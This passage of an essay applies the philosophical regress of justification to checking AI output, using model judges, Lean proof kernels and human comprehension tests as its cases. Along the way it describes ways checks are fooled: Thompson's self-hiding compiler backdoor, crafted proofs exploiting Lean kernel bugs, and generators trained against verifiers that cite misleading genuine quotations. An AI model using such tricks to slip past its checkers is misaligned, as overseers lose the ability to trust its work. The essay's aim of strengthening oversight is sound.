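Foundationalists reply that some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs, and that everything else rests on these. They deny premise 1 for a special class of checkers. According to UC Davis lecture notes on the philosopher William Alston, his version of the view lets a foundation rest on something that isn't a belief, perhaps sense experience.

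This reply is weak if the foundation is just another language model. One developer could stop at Claude and another at GPT, and if the two models disagreed, neither developer could answer Sextus. The checking has to end with something different in kind from the models being checked. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, formally requires that the source of a verdict not share the error mechanism of the system under test. Yin therefore treats a second language model as "external but not independent" and ranks it the same as a model that vouches for itself. Yin is right that being external isn't enough, but this ranking seems too harsh, since different models share only some of their mistakes.

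A sound foundation also supports only the claims that rest on it. In one of Yin's cases, a verifier had passed all 42 of its own tests, but the model it was checking passed it the wrong subproblems. Its verdicts on those could be correct and still be useless for the original problem. Similarly, a test that sends a payment request twice and counts the charges is good evidence that customers will pay once, but not that the shop owner understands the report.

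### Support that runs in both directions

Coherentists deny premise 3. They think that beliefs can support one another, like the answers in a crossword, and that justification belongs to the whole set. Mutual support does seem to provide some justification. Suppose two models read the same number from a scanned table, and each is right 90% of the time. There are many ways to misread a number, so if their mistakes are unrelated, they will rarely make the same one. Almost every number they agree on will be right, even though nobody verified either model first.

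But suppose that a smudge makes both models misread the same digit in 5% of the tables, and that each still has a total error rate of 10%. About 5.5% of the numbers they agree on are now wrong. Agreement still helps, but not nearly as much. Two copies of one model could agree every time and be no more accurate than one copy. So coherence is evidence only to the extent that the checkers could have disagreed, and coherence alone can't show that they could have.

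A checker can contribute without being better than the one it checks. In an example from Mahran, one judge of worked solutions reads only the final answer, from 0 to 9, and another reads only the reasoning, which is either valid or flawed. The first judge can distinguish ten groups of solutions and the second only two, but together they can distinguish all 20 combinations. This removes one worry about the regress, that each checker must be checked by a better one, but it does not help a developer find the differences that both judges miss.

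A circle of checks is smallest when a source is used to check itself. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, considers someone who looks at many things, finds that 97% of the beliefs formed by looking were true, and concludes that sight is reliable. But the person could only confirm those beliefs by looking again. Alston argues that this reasoning can still justify its conclusion if a person can be justified in believing what they see without first showing that sight is reliable. It can't persuade anyone who seriously doubts their eyes, because that person won't accept the evidence.

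The problem is worse for language models than for human senses. A verifier that approves everything will also approve all of its own past verdicts. Human senses can contradict each other, as when a stick in water looks bent but feels straight. A self-check is informative only if failure is possible. For example, a developer can ask a model the same question in two different wordings. Contradictory answers count against the model, but consistent answers are much weaker evidence in its favour, because a model can make the same mistake twice.

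### Reasons without end

Infinitists, of whom Peter Klein is the best known, accept the endless chain. They hold that a belief can be justified if a further reason is always available, even though nobody can go through all the reasons. They therefore reject the argument's use of premise 4, since trust doesn't require anyone to finish the series.

It sounds like an odd thing to say about software, but the philosophers David Atkinson and Jeanne Peijnenburg have shown that an endless chain can produce a definite probability. Suppose that a checker approved by a reliable checker is itself reliable with probability *a*, and one approved by an unreliable checker is reliable with probability *b*. If *r*ₙ is the probability that checker *n* is reliable, and checker *n* + 1 approved it, then

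*r*ₙ = *b* + (*a* − *b*) *r*ₙ₊₁.

If *a* is below 1 and *b* is above 0, each step back multiplies the influence of the far end of the chain by *a* − *b*, so that influence shrinks as the chain gets longer. In an endless chain, the probability is *b*/(1 − *a* + *b*).

With *a* = 95% and *b* = 50%, that limit is about 91%. After only five approvals, the first checker has a 91% chance of being reliable if the last one was reliable and 89% if it wasn't, so the last checker's reliability hardly matters. But similar models tend to have similar faults, so a checker approved by an unreliable one may nearly always be unreliable too. If *b* falls to 5%, the two probabilities after five approvals are 80% and 20%, and the first checker's reliability depends heavily on that of the last, which nobody has checked.

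The calculation also takes *a* and *b* as given, but someone has to estimate them, and a sceptic can ask how. Infinitism therefore shows that an endless chain isn't absurd in principle, but a developer with a handful of similar models can't build one that would make much difference.

### Reliable without proof

The boldest reply is to reject premise 1 for every checker. According to process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The process has to produce mostly true beliefs, but the believer doesn't first have to prove that it does. Alston writes of the sceptic's argument in *Level-Confusions in Epistemology* (1980), "The regress never gets started."

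Alston thinks the argument confuses whether a belief is justified with whether someone is justified in saying that it is. He compares this to eating. Whether food nourishes someone depends on what it is made of, not on whether they have ruled out that it is cardboard. On this view, a shop owner who relies on a good reader model can learn from its output that the report is clear, even if nobody has measured how good the model is.

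This is a strong answer to the claim that *no* verdict deserves trust, but it is less useful to a developer choosing a reader model. The developer is asking Alston's second question, whether this model is one of the reliable ones, and Alston agrees that answering such a question takes further evidence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes Laurence BonJour's well-known objection to the view that a reliable process is enough to justify a belief. In his example, Norman is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence that he has this power. One day he simply finds himself believing that the President is in New York. A reliable process produced the belief, yet most people feel that Norman isn't justified in holding it. A developer who releases reports because an untested reader model approved them is in much the same position, even if the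 model is excellent. *Alston's “Epistemic Level Confusion” and Disguised Fideism* makes the related complaint that Alston's reply turns rationalists into people who rely on faith in reason.

Goldman later responded that people judge a belief by whether it comes from a process on their mental list of processes with good records. Clairvoyance isn't on most people's lists. This account describes quite well how developers treat checkers, and it makes evidence relevant again, because a process gets onto the list through its record.

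A checker's reliability also depends on which class of cases is counted. Alston notes that seeing a tree is a case of judging trees by sight, of judging nearby things by sight, and of judging the surroundings by the senses, and that each may have its own success rate. Likewise, a report about refunds is also a report about payments and about software. Suppose a reader model is right about 96% of software reports, 90% of payment reports and 70% of refund reports. All three rates apply to its verdict on a refund report. The refund rate is the most relevant to the shop owner, but it rests on the fewest cases.

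### A second regress, about understanding

A person or a marker has to understand a reader model's answer as well as decide whether to believe it. When the shop's reader model was asked whether the fix covered refunds, it answered "No, not until the next deployment." An owner who doesn't know what a deployment is can't tell from this when refunds will be covered. Another model could explain the answer, but somebody might misread that explanation too.

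The marker's understanding limits which errors it can catch. Mahran defines an "echo test", in which an evaluator sends a message and accepts any reply that it can't distinguish from the original. This is close to asking a reader model for a restatement. A system that copies the message will pass, which is one reason to require that the restatement use different wording. If the marker can't distinguish "every test passed" from "every test passed except one", it will accept a restatement that confuses them.

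Lewis Carroll described a regress of this sort in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a triangle are equal to the same thing, but it does not accept the conclusion that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles adds a third premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts this too, but still won't draw the conclusion. It now wants a fourth premise, that if the first three are true, the conclusion must be true, and after that it will want a fifth.

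The usual moral is that adding a rule of inference to the list of statements isn't enough, because at some point the reasoner has to draw the conclusion. A reader model could fail as the Tortoise does. It could correctly restate that the payment test hasn't run and that nobody should switch on an untested fix, then advise the owner to switch it on. Asking for more restatements would not expose the failure.

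Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the corresponding problem about meaning in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding two. The pupil does so correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012, and insists he is going on in the same way. The teacher can explain the rule again, but the pupil can interpret the explanation oddly too. If following a rule always required interpreting it, nothing could settle how to follow it correctly. Wittgenstein answers that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that it shows in what people do when they follow the rule or go against it.

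This suggests that a comprehension test should end with an action where possible. The tester could give the reader model a simulated control panel and instructions to switch on the payment fix only if the test against the real service has passed. A program can then record the switch's position without understanding the report. The tester can also give the model a report in which the test did pass, to check that it isn't just leaving switches off out of caution.

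This ends the regress of interpretation, but a person still has to decide which position is right, and a switch shows much less than a full restatement. The pupil's case also illustrates a limit of tests in general. Five hundred correct steps did not show what the pupil would do after 1,000, and a reader model that acts correctly on many reports may misread the next. A developer doesn't need to settle the separate philosophical question of whether a model that passes really understands anything, because the check needs only a reliable connection between the model's success and the shop owner's.

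### Three parallels from science, software and logic

The sociologist Harry Collins found a similar regress in physics. In 1969 Joseph Weber announced that his detector had picked up gravitational waves. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. To tell whose detector was good, they needed to know whether there were waves to detect, but they needed a good detector to find that out. Collins called this the experimenter's regress and argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that experiments alone had not settled the dispute.

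Physicists tried to escape this regress by calibrating their cylinders with small electrical pulses of known strength. Collins replied that this assumed a gravitational wave would affect a cylinder the same way a pulse did. The philosopher Allan Franklin thought Collins was too pessimistic, because Weber's critics had other good reasons to reject his result, including errors in his analysis.

Collins's point about pulses applies almost exactly to planted flaws, which may be easier to catch than natural ones. The larger regress applies only where nobody has another way to find the right answer. That was true of gravitational waves in the 1970s, and it is true of a strong model's work on a problem that no person can judge. There is usually another way to check legibility, because a developer can ask shop owners questions about the report and see whether they answer correctly.

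Ken Thompson's lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) shows how a checker can hide its own corruption. A compiler is a program that translates source code, which people can read, into machine code, which computers run. Thompson described this attack:

1. Change the compiler so that, whenever it translates the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. Change it again so that, whenever it translates a compiler, it adds both of these changes.
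3. Translate the altered compiler once, then delete the changes from its source code.

The source code is now clean, but the compiler in use will still corrupt every new version of itself, so reading the source won't reveal the problem. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people from code they have no reason to trust.

David A. Wheeler developed an answer in 2005 and extended it in a 2009 dissertation. A tester translates the compiler's clean source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to translate the same source code again. If the original compiler has not been tampered with, the final compiler should match it bit for bit. If the original contains Thompson's trick, the two will differ, unless the second compiler contains a matching trick. Wheeler applied the method to GCC, a widely used compiler, and he also used it to detect a Lisp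 compiler that had been deliberately corrupted.

The second compiler can be unproven and have many other faults, as long as it doesn't share this one. That is a counterexample to the idea that each checker must be verified before it can verify anything else, and it is the part of Wheeler's answer that applies to language models. The bit-for-bit comparison doesn't carry over, because two good models will describe the same report in different words, and when they agree on a multiple-choice answer they may be making the same mistake. A trained model also has no readable source code that specifies what it should do. Even for compilers, a match shows only that the program corresponds to its source, which could itself be malicious.

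In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved a famous limit on self-checking. A consistent formal system with precisely stated rules and enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. (A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite.) A stronger system may be able to prove the first one consistent, but then the stronger system's consistency is in question.

A simpler observation behind the theorem does carry over to models. In standard logic, an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that it is consistent, so a system's proof of its own consistency would be no reassurance. A model's approval of itself is worth little for much the same reason, since a bad model might approve of itself too. The theorem itself does not carry over, because a language model's verdicts are not proofs from fixed axioms. It doesn't stop a model from correctly estimating that it is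 wrong 8% of the time, or a program from checking a particular proof.

Gumbau Mezquita draws a much broader conclusion from Gödel and from Rice's theorem, which shows that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has some given property. Gumbau Mezquita argues that any supervisor able to audit a fully general AI would have to be just as general, so a tower of supervisors meets the same obstacle at every level. This obstacle applies to a single procedure that must always answer and never be wrong. But a checker can decline to answer in hard cases, or reject some safe systems along with the unsafe ones. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that a single fixed, finite system may be verifiable, although the work may take impractically long. Checking a three-sentence report about refunds is a much narrower task than the one the theorems rule out.

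### Certainty and error rates

The same paper proves that for any limited checking scheme that doesn't reject correct evidence, there is some way for a system to change over time that the scheme approves at every stage, even though the system keeps violating the property in question. So no such scheme can guarantee that the property holds. But the proof doesn't show how often these failures would happen, which is mostly what a developer needs to know when deciding whether to use a reader model.

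The regress argument succeeds if "deserves trust" in premise 1 means "is certain to be right". If it means "has an error rate low enough for the job", the premise has to change, because a developer can learn something about a checker's error rate from another checker that nobody has verified.

Suppose two checkers mark reports as clear or unclear. The first is wrong at a rate *e*₁ and the second at a rate *e*₂, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is

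*d* = *e*₁ + *e*₂ − 2*e*₁*e*₂.

If both checkers are right more than half the time, neither can have an error rate higher than *d*, the rate at which they disagree. For example, if they disagree on 12% of reports, each is wrong on at most 12%, apart from sampling error. With 1,000 reports, the sampling error is about two percentage points either way.

A third checker makes it possible to work out the actual rates. If *d*₁₂ is how often the first and second disagree, and so on, then

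(1 − 2*e*₁)² = (1 − 2*d*₁₂)(1 − 2*d*₁₃) / (1 − 2*d*₂₃).

Suppose the three rates of disagreement are 14%, 23% and 26%. The right-hand side is 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48, or 0.81, so 1 − 2*e*₁ is 0.9 and the first checker is wrong 5% of the time. This calculation doesn't require an answer key, and medical statisticians use related methods to assess diagnostic tests when there is no perfect test to compare them with.

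The formula's weak point is its assumption that the checkers' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose that all three checkers misjudge the same one report in ten, perhaps because they understand jargon that people don't, and that their error rates on the rest are as before. They never disagree about those reports, so the rates of disagreement fall to 12.6%, 20.7% and 23.4%. The formula now puts the first checker's error rate at 4.6%, when the true figure is 14.5%. The shared mistakes have made the checker look slightly better than before, and nobody could detect the problem from the three rates alone. Yampolskiy's hope that more checking always brings more confidence faces the same difficulty, because the additional checkers may miss the same flaws.

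The developer also needs separate rates for false passes and false alarms, not just a single overall rate. Both may change once a generator has trained against the checker.

Knowing a checker's error rate therefore requires evidence that the checkers make different mistakes, not an endless series of verified checkers. People can provide some of that evidence. In the example with the shared jargon, the formula predicts that the first checker will misjudge roughly nine of 200 reports, but the true rate implies 29. A panel of shop owners who answered questions about those reports could make a fair number of mistakes and still reveal a gap that large.

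## Where checking can stop

In practice, every chain of checks ends at a stopping point, which is something people rely on without a further check of the same kind. It may be a short program, a fixed rule, a labelled sample, a careful reader or a bank statement. Some of these are very good for telling whether a text is correct, but the best one for that purpose is nearly useless for telling whether anyone understands the text.

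### A small program that checks every step

That stopping point is the core of a proof checker. Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. The work happens in stages:

1. Someone writes the theorem in Lean's formal language.
2. A person or a language model writes a proof, usually with shortcuts for the routine parts.
3. Lean's automation expands the shortcuts until every step is explicit.
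4. A much smaller program, the kernel, tests whether each step follows by one of a fixed list of logical rules.

If the proof contains A and "if A then B", and then concludes B, the kernel checks that the two As match and accepts the step. It needs no information about what A means. It avoids the regress in Carroll's Tortoise story because it applies the rule instead of requiring another premise.

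Everything outside the kernel can be large and unreliable. A language model may guess wrong at the second stage, or a faulty shortcut may produce nonsense at the third, but a sound kernel rejects the result either way. TPTP's *Trusting the Verifier*, a slide from a project on automatic theorem proving, gives the principle as "A weak trusted system is more trusted", since such a system handles only small steps. A more capable checker could accept bigger steps and save work, but it would have to decide which ones are safe, and each decision could be wrong. People can also read a short program in full, or write a second version independently and see whether the two agree, but they can't do either with the billions of numbers inside a language model.

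Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, wrote a checker for Lean in Lean itself so that he could prove theorems about the checker. It runs 20% to 50% slower than Lean's original checker, can check the whole of Mathlib (Lean's main library of mathematics), and comes with a proof that parts of it are correct. Lean checks that proof too, so the checking is still circular. This is less worrying than two language models checking each other, because people can read the programs involved.

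In August 2026 Anthropic used Lean to check a proof far too long for anyone to read. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took Wiles a year to repair. The published version ran to 129 pages, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how a team of Claude agents wrote a formal version in 11 days, with 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities, but contributed no other mathematics.

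The agents also served as verifiers, reviewing one another's statements before trying to prove them, and they made mistakes. On the last day, an agent reported that it had approved a false lemma (an intermediate statement used to prove a larger theorem). Another agent had found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. If nobody had noticed, the agents might have wasted days on the lemma, but a sound kernel would have rejected any proof of it. A model is much safer as a checker when a stricter check follows it, because its false passes then only waste effort.

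The team then recompiled all 29,511 theorems from source as a single project. A tool called comparator confirmed that the final statement matched a reference file and replayed the proof through Lean's kernel. Nanoda, a separate kernel written in another programming language, also accepted every declaration.

### When the small program is wrong

A short program can still contain a bug. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it even though it was invalid. Lean's kernel had skipped a check on certain unusual definitions, and a malicious program could use the gap to prove any statement, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

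The "disproof" also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written kernel. According to extracts from the developers' account, posted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, nanoda made the check that Lean's kernel skipped but had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both. Carneiro's checker had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its treatment of these definitions was copied from there. This is roughly the pattern one would expect from the evidence on language models that share a developer. However, two language models often make the same mistake by accident, whereas someone had to build a proof to get past both Lean's kernel and nanoda.

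The way this fault was fixed is a better argument for small checkers than a spotless record would be. The developers proposed a fix an hour after receiving the report. The fault was in a specific piece of code, and anyone could recheck an old proof with the corrected kernel. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues needed 20,000 new training examples to stop a verifier from approving empty answers, and had no way to show that it had no other weaknesses.

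The mark Lean shows for a checked theorem can also depend on more than the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a proof only a few lines long that earned the two blue ticks Lean uses for this mark. Lean allows a proof to use the result of a calculation run in compiled code without checking it. The security company found a calculation for which the compiled code and Lean's logical definition gave different results. When the calculation was to take one byte of text from an absurdly distant position, the definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. The proof could therefore derive that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement follows. The kernel was working properly. Lean can print a list of a proof's assumptions on request, and the list for this proof includes an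 extra one for the compiled code.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends stronger checks as the risk of deception rises:

| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Blue ticks | The kernel has accepted a proof of this statement, given the files it builds on |
| List of assumptions | Unfinished steps, invented axioms and reliance on compiled code become visible |
| Replay through the kernel | Most theorems that a program slipped past the kernel fail |
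| Comparator with several kernels | The statement has to match one written in advance, and a bug has to affect every kernel |

The manual puts unreviewed proofs by AI in the same category as malicious ones, and recommends the last check for both. Even with that check, it lists some remaining assumptions, including that no person has made a mistake in stating the theorem.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

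Another mathematical result of 2026 shows how easily that could happen. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by showing that, for some fixed δ above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n*¹⁺ᵟ such pairs.

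In *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, Morrison specifies in a note to the formal version of the claim that distance means the ordinary straight-line distance between two points. Lean also offers another distance, the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps, which would make the theorem trivial. If half the points were on the left side of a unit square and half on the right, every left-right pair would have a horizontal gap of 1 and a vertical gap of at most 1. Each pair's distance would then be exactly 1, so 100 points would give at least 2,500 such pairs. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the theorem would not be about Erdős's problem.

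Two sensible ways of stating that a conjecture is false can also differ in strength. Reservoir's *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*, an entry in Lean's package index, describes a formal version of a one-page disproof by Levent Alpöge. The disproof shows that for every constant *C* some large sets have more than *n* to the power 1 + *C*/log log *n* pairs. This contradicts what Erdős wrote in 1946, but it is weaker than OpenAI's result, because *C*/log log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows and δ does not. Someone told only that Lean had confirmed the conjecture to be false would not know which of the two results it had checked.

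According to a companion package, Reservoir's *erdos-unit-distance-comparator*, users need to audit only one short file, which defines the count of pairs and states the theorem. That leaves much less to check, but the person who reads the file still has to understand it. A reader model could help. If the file used the wrong kind of distance, the model's answer to how many unit distances there are between two columns of points would expose the error.

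Formal proofs may also rely on ordinary ones. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a 14,831-line formal version of OpenAI's disproof that uses two earlier theorems from the literature without proving them. The researchers compared their statements of both theorems with the cited sources by hand. Logical Intelligence's separate version, reported in *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026), relies on the same two theorems. For those theorems, checking stops with the mathematicians who read the original papers.

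Proofs about software have the same limit. Suppose someone proves in Lean that the shop's program never charges the same order number twice. If the program gives each repeated request a new order number, the theorem is true but customers still pay twice. In a real case reported on kirancodes.me, the writer tested lean-zip, a file-compression program with a proof of correctness in Lean. A specially made 156-byte file caused a memory error in the software that Lean programs run on, which the proof did not cover.

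### What nine readers added

Most mathematicians first saw OpenAI's disproof as a written argument, and nine of them published their reactions. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) includes a shorter version of the proof that people had worked through and simplified. Daniel Litt, whom OpenAI had asked to check the argument, was soon convinced. But there were fewer than nine separate checks, since Timothy Gowers writes that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail.

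Gowers, a Fields medallist, also had a misunderstanding that no kernel could have caught, because the proof was valid and his mistake was about what it proved. When he first heard about the result on a video call, he thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He learned only from an email the next morning that the model had disproved it. A single comprehension question would have revealed the mistake.

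People who studied the proof could soon do new things with it. Will Sawin noticed that one prime number was enough where the model had used many, and explained why the method runs into trouble on two related problems. The group's version gives an explicit exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, and that tiny excess over 1 is enough. Others traced the main ideas to earlier papers that the model's write-up had not properly credited. Thomas Bloom judges an AI proof partly by whether it has taught mathematicians something new about the problem, and he concluded, with some qualifications, that this one had.

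This sort of reading works only while proofs are short. Victor Wang thought that the checking had gone smoothly because the argument fits in a few pages, and that people would have been less willing to check a longer one. Melanie Wood warned that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one.

The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem can be verified without convincing a human reader, but hardly anyone could read it. In an assessment that Anthropic published, Claude listed "Not readable as mathematics" among the proof's drawbacks. The files have no comments, the names of intermediate results are machine-generated, and roughly two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeat statements from other files word for word. Little is lost in this case, because the proof follows an argument that mathematicians have studied since the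 1990s. But if the only explanation of a new theorem were a 13-million-line formal proof, mathematicians would be certain that the theorem was true without understanding why.

Anthropic doesn't think formal proofs should replace readable ones. It released Claude's work on the Riemann zeta function with a formal version in Lean. According to the announcement's changelog, it still had to replace the accompanying paper in August 2026 with one that Claude had revised for clarity, a task Lean couldn't help with.

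### Questions with exact answers

Few reports on finished work are proofs, but many contain claims that a simple program can check. It can test whether a quotation appears in its source, whether a column of figures adds up, or whether a log shows a pass for every test the report mentions. Like a proof checker's kernel, such a program applies the same rule every time, and when it makes a mistake, someone can find the line of code responsible.

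To check a quotation, the program standardizes the spacing and punctuation in both texts and searches the source for the quoted words. Failing to find them is a strong reason to hold the report back. A quotation that does appear in the source may still mislead. The generator that Wen and colleagues trained quoted genuine fragments of a passage in support of wrong answers, and those quotations would all have passed this check. If the source is missing, the program should report that it could not check the quotation, because passing it by default would reward a generator for citing documents that nobody can open.

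For the shop's report, a rule could count the passes in the test log and catch the false claim about the forty tests. Something still has to turn the sentence "All the other tests passed" into the condition "the log shows 40 passes", and if a model does that, it may misread the sentence. A safer design has the generator fill in a form with the number of tests that passed, failed and did not run. A program compares the form with the log, and a reader model fills in the same form from the prose. If the two forms differ, that points to a problem with the wording, because the program has already confirmed the numbers in the generator's form.

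Fixed rules can do little more than this to check understanding. A rule can mark an answer once someone has chosen the question and the answer key, but it can't establish whether the shop owner knows what a deployment is.

### Planted flaws and labelled samples

Where no exact rule exists, a developer can still estimate how often a checker fails by planting flaws for it to find. Suppose the developer plants 300 flaws and the checker catches them all. If its true miss rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate on flaws of this sort is below about 1%. When a checker misses none, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of planted flaws.

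| Flaws planted | Flaws missed | Upper limit on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 75 | 0 | 3.9% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The second row matters because a generator trained against the checker may produce mostly one kind of flaw. If the 300 flaws are divided into four kinds with 75 each, such as reports that are clear but wrong and reports with an omission, a perfect score shows only that the miss rate for each kind is below about 4%.

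Flaws that occur naturally are better evidence than flaws added on purpose, but they take far longer to collect. If 5% of reports are unclear, people have to read about 6,000 reports to find 300 unclear ones. At five minutes each, that takes 500 hours.

Many developers save that time by having a model supply the labels. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 code samples, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with another model. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of model judges, notes that no person audited any scoring decision. Labels like these can be useful, but the checking then ends with a model rather than a person.

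A more careful approach combines a few human labels with many from a judge model, and uses the human labels to correct for the judge's mistakes. Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2024) that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

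The reduction in human labels depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the standard correction reduces the number of human labels needed by at most a fraction ρ². In the earlier example of 200 questions, the reader model and the shop owners agreed 75% of the time, but ρ² is only about 0.11. A developer who would otherwise need 1,000 human answers to estimate how often owners understand the reports would still need about 890. Reducing the 1,000 to 500 would require a correlation of about 0.71.

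*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a correction that uses the judge's true and false positive rates and allows them to vary between groups of outputs. But all such methods estimate an average, so a developer can learn that roughly 4% of released reports are unclear but not which ones.

### Graders who change their minds

This arithmetic treats the human label as fixed, but people's standards can change while they are grading. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduces EvalGen, a tool to help developers check their model judges. A model suggests criteria, such as a length limit, which the user can edit, and then writes several candidate tests for each one. While the model writes the tests, the user marks some outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the tests that best match those marks.

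In a study by Shankar and colleagues, nine professionals who build products with language models graded a model's outputs. They needed criteria to do this, but grading was also how they worked out what their criteria were. Some refined their criteria as they saw more outputs and went back to change earlier marks. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and conclude that nobody can settle the criteria completely before looking at what the model produces. Anyone who has marked a pile of essays will find this believable, but a study of nine people and one task can't show how common or how large the drift is.

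A shop owner might approve twenty reports, then read one that mentions refunds and realize that all of them should have said when customers would get their money back. The early labels then reflect a standard the owner no longer holds. The developer can ask the owner to label the first twenty again at the end and count how many labels have changed.

Drift in the owner's opinions affects comprehension questions less than ratings. If the owner answers that the payment test did not run, that answer is right or wrong according to the log, whatever the owner later thinks. The drift does affect which questions to ask, so the developer will probably need to add some after the first batch.

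Shankar and colleagues also point out that a person could fully validate a model judge only by labelling every output, which would make the judge unnecessary. A judge saves work only if people leave some outputs unread, and checking a sample limits the resulting risk but does not remove it.

### People helped by a second model

If checking stops with people, a model might help them check better. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports an early test of this. Researchers trained models to critique summaries, then showed one group of people eight critiques of each summary and gave a control group no help. The first group found 50% more flaws in summaries written by a model. In summaries that other people had deliberately made misleading, they found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for the control group.

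These figures show that human labels can be unreliable too. Without help, people missed nearly three-quarters of the planted flaws, although evaluating a summary took only about ten minutes. They still missed more than half when given eight critiques.

The models were also better at predicting that an answer was flawed than at describing the flaw, and this gap did not seem to shrink in larger models. This matters for any check that relies on explanations, because a verifier may correctly reject a report without giving the shop owner a reason they can follow.

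The study is dated, since its models were much weaker than current ones. In 2024 OpenAI applied the method to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. For naturally occurring bugs, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The model also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and made fewer false reports, which is a modest reason to keep a person involved. The automated code reviewers that companies now run on every change do much the same job.

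A critique is most useful as a stopping point when the person can confirm it by looking. The owner can confirm "The report does not say that the payment test passed" by checking one sentence. If the critique is "The deduplication logic is unsound under concurrency", the owner has two texts to trust instead of one. Critiques can therefore extend what people can check, but only until the critiques themselves become hard to understand. The owner should be tested with the helper only if the same helper will be available when the owner makes the decision.

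### What the reader does next

The last place checking can stop is the result. Both the shop owner and a reader model can be tested with the instruction to switch on the payment fix only if the test against the real service has passed.

A bad result doesn't by itself show that the owner misunderstood, because the report may have been false. The tester needs two comparisons, one with what the report told the owner and one with the facts:

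| Report | What the owner does | Fits the report | Fits the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly states that the test has not run | Leaves the fix off | Yes | Yes |
| Correctly states that the test has not run | Switches it on | No | No |
| Falsely states that the test passed | Switches it on | Yes | No |
| Falsely states that the test passed | Leaves it off after misreading | No | Yes |

The "Fits the report" column measures understanding. In the last row, two mistakes cancel out, so someone who looked only at the payments would think everything had gone well.

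A check on understanding can end at only one point, when the owner acts correctly on the report and could not have done so without it. When a reader model passes a report, somebody still has to ask whether people would do the same. When a panel passes it, somebody can ask whether the panel resembles the owner. Once the owner has acted correctly because of the report, there is no other reader left to compare with. The premise that every verdict needs a verified checker doesn't apply to the owner's action, because that action is the purpose of the text rather than a verdict on it. The TPTP slide makes a similar claim about automatic provers, that only empirical verification gets out of the cycle of doubt.

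The test has to depend on something the owner does, because their opinion would be less reliable. People can feel sure they have understood when they have not, as Gowers did for an evening, and they can be persuaded by arguments for wrong answers.

One good objection to relying on results is that an action may succeed by luck. The controls for a reader model apply here too, so some reports should call for switching the fix on, and some owners should decide without seeing any report. A developer also needs 59 correct decisions in a row to be 95% confident that fewer than one owner in twenty misreads reports of this kind.

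A second objection is that a switch tests very little of what the report contains. The mathematician quoted in Fortune (2026) says that understanding an idea means being able to "make it fit in your brain" well enough to regenerate the result from it. Sawin came close to that standard with the unit distance proof. The shop owner will never meet it with the payment software, but doesn't have to rebuild the software. The engineer who maintains it may have to, and a fair test for the engineer would be to change the code after reading the report and see whether repeated payments still count only once.

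The third objection is that real results can arrive late and do damage. Nobody should learn that a report was unclear from customers who have paid twice. Most of the testing can use a practice copy of the control panel, where flipping the wrong switch does no harm. This assumes the copy is realistic, which the developer can check by comparing practice decisions with a smaller number of real ones.

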